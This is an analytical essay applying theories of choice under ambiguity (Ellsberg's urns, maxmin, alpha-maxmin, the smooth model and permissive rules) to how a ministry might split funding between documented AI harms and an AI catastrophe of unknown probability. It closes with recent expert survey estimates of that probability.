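# Ambiguity Aversion and the Choice Between Documented AI Harms and a Catastrophe of Unknown Probability

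## What ambiguity aversion is and why it matters for AI priorities

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. Someone who has it would rather bet on a fair coin than a bent one, even if she can pick either side and doesn't know which side the bend favors. It matters for AI priorities because a ministry or foundation with a limited budget has to decide how to spend it on two kinds of danger. It can spend on reducing harms that AI systems already cause, such as fraud with cloned voices or faulty automated decisions about benefits. Officials can count these cases, at least roughly, and check whether a measure reduces them. Or it can spend on preventing an AI catastrophe, meaning a disaster on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. No such event has happened, and nobody can state its probability with confidence.

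People who work on AI policy have argued over this choice for years. Those who put present harms first point out that the victims already exist and that funders can see whether their help works. They add that talk of extinction diverts money and political attention to a speculative event, sometimes to the benefit of companies whose products cause harm today. Those who put catastrophe first reply that an irreversible disaster would leave no chance to learn from it, and that the stakes are so large that even a small probability justifies a great deal of effort. Many people dislike the framing altogether, since independent testing or legal liability may help with both problems. Still, money spent on one team can't be spent on another, so someone has to decide how to divide the budget.

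Both camps can cite the unknown odds of catastrophe, but they draw opposite conclusions from them. To work out who is right, we need to be careful about what "unknown odds" means.

### Risk, ambiguity and ignorance

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), wanted to explain why businesses earn profits that competition ought to wipe out. He argued that "risk" sometimes means a quantity people can measure and sometimes something they can't, and that only the second kind gives rise to true profit. He kept the word "risk" for the measurable kind and called the other "uncertainty".

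Knight distinguishes risk from uncertainty by whether anyone can form a group of similar cases. A fire insurer doesn't know which house will burn, but it knows roughly how many in ten thousand will, so it can treat the losses as a regular cost. Uncertainty arises when a case is so nearly unique that it belongs to no such group. Documented AI harms fit the category of measurable risk fairly well, since a bank with several years of fraud records has a group of similar cases. The fit is loose because victims under-report and the technology changes from year to year. An AI catastrophe falls under uncertainty because there is no group of similar cases from which to estimate its probability.

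Knight thought that, in a single case taken on its own merits, people should act the same way whether or not the probability can be measured. A person who faces one unique decision turns her opinion into something like "so many successes in so many trials" and then feels about it as she would about any other probability. He hedged this heavily, writing that hardly anyone treats a decision as truly isolated, because similar ones will come along and errors partly cancel. The one exception he allowed was a decision with a person's whole fortune or life at stake. Extinction is about as isolated as a case could be, so a strict reading of Knight would have a planner treat a guessed 5 per cent chance of it just like a measured 5 per cent. The distinction between measurable and unmeasurable probabilities alone gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

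John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, made a similar distinction but allowed for degrees of uncertainty. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. He wrote "We simply do not know" about the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, and the obsolescence of a new invention. He added that people have to act anyway, so they behave as if they had multiplied every advantage and disadvantage by its proper probability.

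In a 1921 text reprinted in *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*, Keynes separated the probability of a conclusion from the "weight" of the evidence for it. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. A person may therefore assign a probability of one-half to heads for both a well-tested coin and an untested bent coin, despite having far more evidence about the first, a difference that the probability alone doesn't capture.

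*Risk* means that both the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known. *Ambiguity* means that the outcomes are known but the probabilities are not, or are known only within a range. *Ignorance* means that even the outcomes are unknown. Knight included this too, as a category of events so revolutionary that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgment. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. If experts could confine the probability of an event to between 1.9 and 2 per cent, they would in practice be dealing with risk, whereas with a range from 1 to 99 per cent they would know almost nothing about how likely it was. AI catastrophe fits best under ambiguity, because people can describe the outcome (everyone dead, say, or humans permanently out of power) but cannot put a firm probability on it. It also involves some ignorance, since nobody can list all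 the ways it might happen.

### Expected utility, and why it leaves no room for ambiguity

The standard theory of rational choice treats all of this as risk. It gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good the outcome is to the person choosing, and multiplies that by the outcome's probability. The sum over all outcomes is the option's expected utility:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

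A rational person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds the results, and picks the option with the highest sum. For someone who values money in proportion to its amount, a 50% chance of $100 is worth $50.

The formula needs probabilities, and for a one-off event it isn't obvious where they come from. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave what became the orthodox answer. He proposed postulates about choices between bets that he thought any sensible person would want to obey, and proved that anyone who obeys them behaves *as if* she assigned a single probability to each event and used those probabilities to maximise expected utility. An observer can therefore work out her probabilities from the bets she chooses.

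The decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), used a cricket match to show how bets reveal what a person considers more likely. One throw of a die decides who bats first: Australia if it lands on one, England otherwise. The economist G. L. S. Shackle had claimed that, for a single throw, the only meaningful answer to "who will bat first?" is that we don't know. Ellsberg replied that he would much rather stake a $10 prize on England, and that calling England more likely means having this preference. Up to this point, he agreed with Savage.

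What follows relies mostly on one of Savage's postulates, which he called the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two bets pay the same amount in some event, the size of that shared payment should not affect which bet a person prefers. If the event happens, the two bets pay the same, and if it doesn't, neither makes the shared payment, so changing its size gives her no reason to switch.

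A ministry that followed Savage would assign a probability to AI catastrophe, however shaky the estimate, and then treat it exactly like the probability of card fraud, so ambiguity would not affect its decision.

### The two urns

Ellsberg then described a situation in which he thought many reasonable people would refuse to follow the postulates. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed ratio, with anywhere from zero to 100 of them red. A player who bets on a colour wins $100 if that colour is drawn and nothing if it isn't.

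People typically don't care which colour they bet on within either urn. When they can bet on red from either the known or the unknown urn, most choose the known urn, and they choose it again when the bet is on black.

Each choice seems harmless, but no probability fits both. Write r for the chance of red that the player attaches to the unknown urn.

1. She prefers red from the known urn, where the chance is ½. So r must be less than ½.
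2. The unknown urn holds only red and black, so her chance of black there is 1 − r.
3. She prefers black from the known urn, where the chance is again ½. So 1 − r must be less than ½, which makes r greater than ½.

No probability can be both less and greater than one half, so an observer could not infer her beliefs from her bets. Ordinary risk aversion does not explain her choices, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing. However much or little she dislikes risk, she should want the best chance of the $100.

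A player who could choose the colour might flip a fair coin to decide which one to name, and her chance of winning from the unknown urn would then be exactly one half, whatever was inside it. Ellsberg ruled this out by having the questioner fix the colour in each comparison. He also reported that some people are indifferent between the urns, and that a small minority prefer the unknown urn for both colours, a preference that violates the postulates as much as the majority's choices do.

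### The urn with three colours

The second problem is what people usually mean by the Ellsberg paradox, and it tests the sure-thing principle directly. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The player compares A with B, then C with D.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
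| A: red | $100 | $0 | $0 | exactly 1/3 |
| B: black | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| C: red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| D: black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | exactly 2/3 |

The most common pattern is to prefer A to B and D to C. If the player has probabilities for the three colours, preferring A to B means she thinks red is more likely than black. Preferring D to C means she thinks "black or yellow" is more likely than "red or yellow" and, since yellow is in both, that black is more likely than red. No set of probabilities fits both preferences.

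The table also shows that most people's choices violate the sure-thing principle. A and B both pay nothing on yellow, and C and D both pay $100 on yellow. Otherwise, C is identical to A, and D to B. The principle therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D, but most people prefer A to B and D to C.

The bet on black alone has unknown odds. If it also pays on yellow, the odds are known, because black and yellow together always make up sixty balls. Adding the same payment to the bet on red has the opposite effect, since it turns a known one-in-three chance into anything from one in three to certainty. Adding a payment on yellow to both bets can't change which one pays more in any given draw, but it changes what the player knows about her chances, and she responds to that.

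Ellsberg put these problems mostly to economists and statisticians at seminars. He wanted to know whether people who understood the postulates, and saw that they were breaking them, would change their minds. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu never broke them. Howard Raiffa did and felt guilty about it. Others kept to their choices on reflection, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last tested him. Ellsberg thought the minority who sought out ambiguity were no less reasonable than those who avoided it, and fifty years later he objected to the label "ambiguity aversion" for what he had been studying.

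Ellsberg's description of the majority matters most for AI. He wrote that many people act conservatively when the odds are unclear. They don't expect the worst outcome, but they choose as if it were somewhat more likely than their best estimate. Economists have since turned that idea into several formal rules, which differ in how much extra likelihood they give the worst outcome.

### Two opposite lessons

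Some people conclude that ambiguity aversion favours tackling the harms we can count. The ministry's two programmes look like the two urns. A fraud programme has a record, so officials can predict roughly how many people each million spent will protect. A programme against AI catastrophe might avert the worst event in history or do nothing, and nobody can say how likely either is. Someone who prefers the urn with 50 red balls should therefore prefer the programme with the record.

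Ambiguity aversion also favours work against catastrophe, because people already live with a danger whose odds are unknown. Someone who dislikes unknown odds should pay more to escape that danger than to escape an equally large one with known odds.

We can't use Ellsberg's result to decide between these, because the people he questioned started with no bets and chose which one to take. He didn't ask how much anyone would pay to get rid of a bad bet they already held.

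An example with the unknown urn shows the difference. A player values money in proportion to its amount and is cautious in the way Ellsberg described. Her best estimate is that each colour has a 50 per cent chance, but she treats whichever colour would hurt her as having a 60 per cent chance. If she is offered a ticket that pays $100 when red comes out, she treats red as a 40 per cent chance and will pay at most $40, against $50 for the same ticket on the known urn. If she instead already owes $100 should black come out, she treats black as a 60 per cent chance and will pay up to $60 to cancel the debt, against $50 if the debt depended on the known urn. The same caution lowers the most she will pay for a bet by $10 and raises the most she will pay to remove an exposure by $10.

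A defender of the first lesson can fairly reply that spending to prevent a catastrophe is itself an ambiguous bet, since it pays off only if the catastrophe would otherwise have happened, and the probability of that is unknown. The three-colour urn shows why this needn't count against the spending. Suppose a player's best estimate is that 30 of the 90 balls are black and 30 are yellow, but she values a bet on either colour alone as if there were only 20. A $100 ticket on yellow alone is then worth about $22 to her, and so is one on black. If she holds both, she wins on exactly 60 of the 90 balls, so the pair is worth about $67. Adding the yellow ticket to the black one is therefore worth about $44 to her, twice what the yellow ticket is worth alone. The odds on yellow are still unknown, but the ticket is worth more because it pays only when the black one loses, much as fire insurance pays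 only when there is a fire.

Prevention has this structure if society already faces the danger of catastrophe whether or not the ministry acts, which is hard to deny if there is any danger at all. To that extent, the first lesson is wrong to treat the ministry as a player who starts with no bet. A funder might still choose to see itself that way and care only about what its own grant achieves, rather than how the world turns out. But that is a judgment about what matters, and the urn examples are no evidence for it.

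But the second lesson assumes that the remedy is certain to work. The player who pays $60 is rid of her debt, whereas a ministry can only fund something like a research programme or an inspection regime, which may lower the probability of catastrophe a lot, a little, or not at all, and could conceivably make things worse. If the player had been offered a release that might turn out to be void, also with unknown odds, her caution would have given her a reason to pay more, because the debt frightens her, and a reason to pay less, because she doesn't trust the release. How far this restores the first lesson depends on how ambiguous the remedy's effect is compared with the danger.

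Ellsberg kept the prize at $100 in every comparison so that only the information about the odds varied. In the ministry's choice, the number of people at stake and the cost of helping them vary too. The $10 in the example is a premium on top of an ordinary estimate, and a large enough difference in cost or scale would outweigh it. A ministry can't work out from Ellsberg's urns how many counted cases of fraud it should leave alone to reduce a danger it can't measure.

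## Choosing a decision rule when probabilities are unknown

The ministry needs a decision rule, meaning a procedure for getting from a range of probabilities to a choice, to weigh harms it can count against a danger of unknown probability. Decision theorists have proposed conflicting rules, and applying them all to one small problem is the easiest way to see why they conflict.

Suppose documented AI harms will cost society 10 units. A unit can be whatever the ministry cares about, such as a number of lives or a sum of money. An AI catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. The ministry thinks its probability, if nobody does anything more, lies between 0.1 and 10 per cent, and its best guess is 2 per cent. The budget covers one of two programmes:

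- Programme D removes 6 of the 10 units of documented harm for certain.
- Programme C cuts the probability of catastrophe by a fifth, whatever that probability is.

These round numbers are invented. A real ministry would struggle to justify its range and would not know programme C's effect this precisely, but we can set both problems aside for now.

Write p for the probability of catastrophe if the ministry does nothing more. With D, 4 units of documented harm remain and the danger stays as it was. With C, all 10 units remain and the danger shrinks to four-fifths of its size. The expected total losses are:

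D: 4 + 1,000p

C: 10 + 800p

| Expected total loss | p = 0.1% | p = 2% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither programme | 11 | 30 | 110 |
| Programme D | 5 | 24 | 104 |
| Programme C | 10.8 | 26 | 90 |

Programme C saves 200p units, where p is the probability of catastrophe, and D saves 6. D is therefore better when p is below 3 per cent, and C is better when p is above it. The rules conflict because this break-even probability falls inside the ministry's range. If the range stopped at 2.5 per cent, D would be better throughout and the rules would agree. If a catastrophe caused a loss of 10,000 units, the break-even probability would drop to 0.3 per cent, and C would be better even at the best guess.

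The table also shows that Programme C makes the ministry's position less ambiguous. Depending on p, the expected loss ranges from 5 to 104 with D and from 10.8 to 90 with C, which is a fifth narrower. C acts as insurance, like the yellow ticket in the three-colour urn.

### Using only the best guess

The simplest rule is to ignore the range and calculate the expected loss from the best guess. At 2 per cent, the expected loss is 24 with D and 26 with C, so the ministry funds D.

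This is Savage's expected utility, with 2 per cent as the ministry's probability. Officials have to defend only one number, and a unit of expected loss counts the same whatever its source. Over hundreds of unrelated decisions of similar size, a ministry whose best guesses are right on average should also lose less this way than by accepting a higher expected loss for the sake of caution every time. That argument is much weaker for a decision as isolated as this one.

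A more basic complaint is that the calculation ignores what Keynes called the weight of the evidence. A ministry that had narrowed the probability to between 1.9 and 2.1 per cent would get the same result, 24 against 26. Programme D is better by 2 units at the best guess, but C is better by 14 at the top of the range. An official who uses only the best guess takes the top of the range into account only to the extent that it influenced the 2 per cent estimate.

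### Maxmin expected utility

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, developed the best-known alternative. Their explanation of Ellsberg's result was that a player facing the unknown urn has too little information to settle on one probability. She therefore considers a set of them, and she values each bet at the lowest expected utility that any probability in the set gives it:

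V(option) = the minimum, over all p in the range, of EU(option, given p)

She then picks the option with the highest V, hence "maxmin". When the outcomes are losses, she picks the option whose highest expected loss is smallest. The cautious player who would pay $40 for a ticket on red, and $60 to cancel a debt that fell due on black, was following this rule with a range of 40 to 60 per cent for each colour.

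Whichever programme the ministry funds, the least favourable probability is 10 per cent. At that probability, the expected loss is 104 with D and 90 with C, so the ministry funds C.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person follows this formula, for some set of probabilities, exactly when her preferences satisfy a short list of conditions. All but two of these conditions are ordinary, for example that she can rank any two options and that her rankings don't go in circles.

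One is *certainty-independence*. If a person prefers bet f to bet g, she should also prefer a coin flip between f and a fixed prize to a coin flip between g and the same prize. Standard theory requires this even when the prize varies with the colour drawn. Gilboa and Schmeidler dropped the requirement for varying prizes because such a prize can cancel the ambiguity in one bet but not in the other, as the yellow ticket did when the player added it to the black one.

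The other is *uncertainty aversion*. If she is indifferent between two bets, she should like a mixture of them at least as much as either. Someone who splits her stake equally between red and black in the unknown urn gets the same payoff whichever colour comes out, so a person who wants protection from her ignorance about the urn will want the mixture.

A ministry that follows maxmin gets a guarantee. If it funds C and the true probability is anywhere in its range, its expected loss is at most 90, and D can't promise that. Nor does it have to decide which probabilities in the range are more plausible than others, which is attractive if it really has no idea. Gilboa and Schmeidler pointed out that their conditions support an older proposal from the statistician Abraham Wald, who recommended minimising the largest expected loss when the experimenter has no probability distribution to start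 from. (Minimax regret, a rule that Savage discussed, minimises the largest shortfall from the best available choice, and it bears mostly on how much to spend.)

The drawback of this guarantee is that the choice depends only on the edge of the range. If new evidence lowers the ministry's best guess from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent but doesn't quite rule out 10 per cent, the maxmin choice stays the same. If instead the best guess doesn't change and the top of the range moves from 3.1 to 2.9 per cent, the choice switches from C to D, although the danger is hardly any different.

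Deciding by the top of the probability range can also justify large sacrifices. Even if D removed all 10 units of documented harm, the ministry would still fund C, because its worst expected loss would be 90 with C and 100 with D. C saves 20 units at the top of the range, so if documented harms were larger, a maxmin ministry would leave nearly 20 units of certain harm in place to fund a programme that saves 4 on the ministry's own best guess.

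People sometimes confuse this rule with a cruder one, also called maximin, that considers only the worst outcome and ignores probabilities. The worst outcome here is that the catastrophe happens, with a total loss of 1,004 under D and 1,010 under C. The cruder rule therefore favors funding D, because C makes catastrophe less likely without ruling it out. The philosopher Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, mentions this as a limiting case with the motto "If we might die in a nuclear war, at least we'll all be healthier!" Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule instead uses the worst *probability* and weighs good and bad outcomes by it in the ordinary way.

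### Weighing the worst case against the best

Few people are as cautious as maxmin requires. Under α-maxmin, a decision-maker looks at both ends of the range and puts a pessimism weight, α, on the worse end:

V(option) = α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility)

An α of 1 gives maxmin, and an α of 0 means judging every option by its best case. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule of this kind long before *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2002) showed which preferences it describes.

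For the ministry, the arithmetic is:

D: 104α + 5(1 − α) = 5 + 99α

C: 90α + 10.8(1 − α) = 10.8 + 79.2α

Programme C has the smaller loss when 19.8α is more than 5.8, that is, when α is above about 0.29. So the ministry would fund C even if its α were far below the maxmin value, as long as it stayed above that threshold.

Ghirardato and colleagues wanted to separate how much ambiguity a person perceives from how much she dislikes it, which maxmin combines. In their definition, a person "unambiguously" prefers f to g if she still prefers f when any third bet is mixed into both. They proved that this happens exactly when f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every probability in a certain set. They interpreted that set as the ambiguity she perceives, and α as her reaction to it. Among people who perceive the same set, a maxmin decision-maker is the most averse to ambiguity.

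In their general model, α can differ from one option to another, which would make it nearly useless for the ministry. But they showed that it can't differ between two options that rank the probabilities in the same order. Both programmes leave the ministry worse off as the probability of catastrophe rises, so the same α must apply to both.

Buchak calls α = 0.5 ambiguity neutral, but using it is not the same as using the best guess. In this problem, choosing a value for α amounts to choosing a probability of catastrophe between 0.1 and 10 per cent, and α = 0.5 gives the midpoint, 5.05 per cent. That is two and a half times the ministry's best guess, and at that probability C wins by 50.4 to 54.5. Matching the best guess would require an α of about 0.19. A ministry with α = 0.25 therefore counts as ambiguity seeking by Buchak's label, although it acts as if the probability of catastrophe were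 almost 2.6 per cent, which is higher than it believes.

The mismatch arises because the best guess of 2 per cent is close to the bottom of the range, as it will be for almost any rare disaster whose upper limit is uncertain by a large factor. Someone who thinks in orders of magnitude would put the middle of 0.1 to 10 per cent at 1 per cent, and would fund D. Nothing in the rule justifies treating the arithmetic midpoint as the fair one.

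The rule also ignores everything between the two ends of the range. Suppose nine experts out of ten put the probability near 0.1 per cent and the tenth says 10 per cent. If the ministry takes the whole span of expert opinion as its range, it will make the same choice as it would if nine experts were near 10 per cent and one said 0.1 per cent. This holds generally, because one of the conditions from which Ghirardato and colleagues derive the rule in effect requires that two options with the same lowest and highest expected utility be ranked equally.

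Ellsberg's own formula from 1961 avoids that defect by using the best estimate directly. It gives the best estimate a weight that reflects one's confidence in it and gives the remaining weight to the worst case. If the ministry gives its best estimate a weight of w, its loss is 24w + 104(1 − w) with D and 26w + 90(1 − w) with C. It funds D only if w is above 0.875. An official who gives the worst case one-eighth of the weight is therefore indifferent, and any further doubt about the 2 per cent figure makes C the better choice. The formula is easy to explain to a minister, though it is still sensitive to the top of the range.

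Papers on α-maxmin define α differently, so a reader has to check each one. Ghirardato and colleagues put α on the minimum expected utility, so a higher α means more caution. Buchak puts it on the maximum, so a person is ambiguity averse when her α is below 0.5. Buchak's example is a trip to the beach whose expected utility lies between 3.3 and 4.7. With α = 0.25, the trip is worth 3.65 under Buchak's definition and 4.35 under Ghirardato and colleagues'.

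The mix-up would change the ministry's decision. An α of 0.25 in Buchak's sense is a pessimism weight of 0.75, which gives expected losses of 79.25 for D and 70.2 for C, so the ministry funds C. If 0.25 is instead read as the pessimism weight, the expected losses are 29.75 for D and 30.6 for C, and the ministry funds D. An adviser who takes the value of α from one paper and the formula from another could therefore recommend the wrong programme.

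### The smooth model

The smooth ambiguity model uses the whole range. The economists Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed calculating in two stages. The decision-maker first works out an option's expected utility under each candidate probability. She then averages the results, weighting each candidate by how plausible she finds it, but before averaging she passes each expected utility through a function φ:

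V(option) = the sum, over the candidate probabilities, of μ(p) × φ(EU(option, given p))

Here μ(p) is the weight on candidate p, and the weights add up to 1. The shape of φ represents the decision-maker's attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the two stages reduce to one and she chooses exactly as if she used her average probability. If φ is concave, meaning that it flattens as expected utility rises, bad results lower the total by more than equally large good results raise it, so she dislikes options whose expected utility varies a lot across candidates.

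To use this rule, the ministry has to say which probabilities it finds plausible. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are two camps of experts. One puts the probability of catastrophe at 10 per cent and the other at 0.1 per cent, and the ministry gives them weights of 0.192 and 0.808 respectively. The weighted average is then 2 per cent, the same as the ministry's best guess.

With losses, a convenient choice of φ is to square each expected loss and minimize the average of the squares. Squaring gives large expected losses disproportionate weight, and its convex curve is the concave shape described above, flipped because losses are minimized.

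D: 0.192 × 104² + 0.808 × 5² ≈ 2,097

C: 0.192 × 90² + 0.808 × 10.8² ≈ 1,649

Taking square roots turns these back into units of loss. The ministry regards D as equivalent to a known expected loss of about 45.8 and C as equivalent to about 40.6, so it funds C. Without the squaring, the figures would be 24 for D and 26 for C, as before. Ambiguity adds nearly 22 units to D's equivalent loss and under 15 to C's, which outweighs D's 2-unit advantage.

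The ministry needs only mild ambiguity aversion to fund C. If it raised its expected losses to a power of about 1.22 instead of 2, it would be indifferent between the programmes. It would fund D at lower powers and C at higher ones. At very high powers only the worst candidate matters, and the rule approaches maxmin, which Klibanoff and colleagues describe as the extreme case of their model, where ambiguity aversion is infinite.

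The weights matter as much as the exponent. Suppose a third camp says 2 per cent, and the ministry moves weight to it from the other two in proportion, so that the average stays at 2 per cent. With squared losses, the ministry keeps funding C until the third camp has about 82 per cent of the weight. So it can choose D under the smooth model too, if it is confident enough in its best guess. Under maxmin, it would keep funding C however confident it was, as long as 10 per cent stayed in the range.

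Klibanoff and colleagues argue that the smooth model's main advantage is that it separates beliefs, which go into the weights, from attitudes, which go into φ. When two maxmin decision-makers use different ranges, an observer can't tell whether they have different information or one is more cautious. The ministry's 10 per cent has the same problem, since it could reflect evidence, if officials included it because some experts defend it, or caution, if they included it to be on the safe side. In the second case, a ministry that also applied a high pessimism weight would be counting its caution twice.

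Klibanoff and colleagues argue that a person may reasonably be more careful about a 20 per cent weight on an expert than about a known 20 per cent chance, because the weight is a much less informed guess than the odds of an objective lottery. A critic can reply that the ministry's difficulty was that it couldn't state the probability of a catastrophe, so it's strange to ask it for the probabilities of several probabilities, which it is even less likely to know. The weights of 0.192 and 0.808 were chosen only to make the experts' estimates average 2 per cent.

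The choice of φ can also make the ministry's decision depend on losses that neither programme affects. Suppose the ministry adds such a loss, perhaps from earthquakes, to every total. This shouldn't change its choice, but with squared losses the ministry switches to D once the extra loss exceeds about 112 units, because squaring increases the ratio of 104 to 5 much more than the ratio of 604 to 505. Klibanoff and colleagues identify a form of φ that avoids this, an exponential with constant ambiguity aversion, under which adding the same amount to every outcome changes nothing. A ministry that used the smooth model would need a reason for picking one curve over another, and it's hard to see what evidence could provide one.

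### Rules that only exclude options

Each of the rules so far needs a best guess, a pessimism weight, or a curve to reach a single verdict, and the evidence doesn't supply any of these. Some philosophers and statisticians think a decision-maker should admit that her evidence may not settle the choice. Their rules exclude options that every probability in the range counts against and permit the rest. Buchak puts these rules in a separate category because they don't express any attitude to ambiguity, whether averse or seeking.

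The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed *E-admissibility* in the 1970s. An option is E-admissible if, for at least one probability in the range, no other available option has a higher expected utility. The statistician Peter Walley defended a weaker condition, *maximality*, in 1991. An option is maximal unless some single alternative has a higher expected utility under every probability in the range.

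E-admissibility and maximality both permit either programme. D has the lower expected loss at 2 per cent and C does at 5 per cent, so both programmes are E-admissible. Neither is better throughout the range, so maximality excludes neither. With only two options the rules always agree, and they permit both options whenever the break-even probability lies strictly inside the range.

The rules can disagree when there are three options. Suppose the ministry could also split the money, which would remove 2.9 units of documented harm and cut the probability of catastrophe by a tenth. The expected loss would then be 7.1 + 900p.

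| Expected total loss | p = 0.1% | p = 3% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme D | 5 | 34 | 104 |
| Programme C | 10.8 | 34 | 90 |
| Split programme | 8 | 34.1 | 97.1 |

The split programme is not E-admissible, because D beats it at probabilities below 3.1 per cent and C beats it above 2.9 per cent, so it is never the best choice. But it is maximal, because neither D nor C beats it at every probability. D does worse than the split above 3.1 per cent, and C does worse below 2.9 per cent. Someone who likes compromises under ignorance will see this as a point in favour of maximality. Levi's side can answer that the split is not the best choice at any probability the ministry takes seriously, so it's hard to say what belief the ministry would be acting on if it chose it.

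Both rules have the advantage of adding nothing to the evidence. If the ministry cannot justify a narrower range, "either is permissible" may be the correct answer, and a more definite one would depend on a weight that somebody made up. The rules can still exclude some options. A programme that cost as much as D and removed only 5 units of documented harm would be ruled out, because D is better whatever the probability of catastrophe. Calculating the break-even probability also shows officials that their disagreement is about whether the probability of catastrophe is above or below 3 per cent.

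But the ministry still doesn't know which programme to fund. The wider the range, the more often this happens, so the rules help least with the dangers people know least about. One solution is to add a second rule for the cases the first leaves open. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* formalises this, using the same set of probabilities for both rules. A choice is "objectively rational" if it is at least as good as the alternative under every probability in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's. Neither programme is objectively rational for the ministry, but C is subjectively rational. The second rule depends on the 10 per cent edge again, though it applies only when the full range doesn't settle the choice.

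Permissive rules also cause trouble over a series of decisions. Suppose the ministry has chosen D, and a new minister replaces it with C, which is permissible. A year later someone proposes replacing C with a cheaper-looking version of D that removes only 5 units of documented harm. Its expected loss is 5 + 1,000p, which equals that of C at 2.5 per cent. That is inside the range, so this switch is also permissible. It leaves the ministry with a programme exactly one unit worse than D, whatever the probability of catastrophe, although the ministry never made a choice the rule forbids. Defenders of these rules can say that the ministry should judge the whole sequence as a single plan, and that the plan ending in the weaker version of D was never permissible while the original was available. This defence works only if the ministry remembers what it turned down and each new minister feels bound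 by it.

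## Setting a range for the probability of an AI catastrophe

The ministry's range of 0.1 to 10 per cent has so far been an arbitrary assumption. A real ministry would have to build its range from evidence and, under maxmin, defend the upper end, because changing the lower end would make no difference to its decision. If the upper end rose from 10 to 25 per cent, the ministry would be prepared to leave nearly 50 units of documented harm in place to fund C, instead of nearly 20.

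Before collecting any figures, officials need to define what they are estimating. The ministry's p covers several kinds of catastrophe and assumes that nobody takes further action. The estimate also needs a deadline, because the probability by 2030 can be much smaller than the probability by 2100. Few published estimates match the ministry's question on all these points.

### The newest estimates

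AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest round in September 2026. The group asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on a Hungarian business site, the group emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About a tenth replied, and the group analysed 1,580 responses. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Of 1,489 answers across three versions of the question, 51 per cent were at least 10 per cent and 26 per cent were at least 25 per cent.

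*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants and a median of 5 per cent. The new figures are older than their publication date suggests, because the researchers answered in December 2024. People at the leading AI companies are also probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

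The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts and of "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests), asked a different question between 19 May and 10 June 2026. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a catastrophe means that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. The median expert gave these probabilities:

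| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or beats the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Half of the experts gave figures at or above these. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave 12 per cent for a catastrophe of this size by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave about 2 per cent. The gap between the estimates for slow and rapid progress is now about as large as the gap between those two groups was then.

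The 0.08 per cent in this table is a probability by 2030, while the 2 and 10 per cent are probabilities by 2100, so the three figures together don't support the ministry's invented range. By 2100, the medians run from 2 to 10 per cent, and the best guess depends on how likely rapid progress is. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the ministry would prefer C even on its best guess once it gave rapid progress more than about a one-in-eight chance, because that guess would then exceed the 3 per cent break-even point.

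The two surveys also count different events. Only the institute's would count a billion deaths followed by humanity's recovery, and only AI Impacts' would count a permanent loss of control in which nobody died. A ministry that cares about both kinds of event should expect their combined probability to be at least as high as either group's estimate.

### Taking the span of expert opinion

The easiest range to form, from the lowest expert estimate to the highest, is useless for this question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that answers to the AI Impacts question, from 1,321 researchers in an earlier round, ran from 0 to 100 per cent. With that range, E-admissibility permits everything, and maxmin makes the ministry act as if catastrophe were certain.

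Some well-placed people also give high estimates. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50 per cent from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who gave no deadline in that statement. It also cites a reported estimate by Marcus Williams of OpenAI of 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

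The choice of a top end therefore sets the price that a maxmin ministry will pay:

| Top of the range | An estimate at that level | Documented harm the ministry would leave in place, at most, to fund C |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Forecasting Research Institute, median expert, slow progress, by 2100 | 4 units (so it funds D, which removes 6) |
| 10% | The same panel, rapid progress; also the AI Impacts median | 20 units |
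| 25% | Roughly the top quarter of AI Impacts respondents | 50 units |
| 50% | Irving | 100 units |
| 100% | The highest answers to the AI Impacts question | 200 units |

Officials could drop the most extreme answers, for example the top and bottom quarters, so that one outlier doesn't determine national policy. But the evidence doesn't establish how many to drop, and the table shows how much the result depends on that choice.

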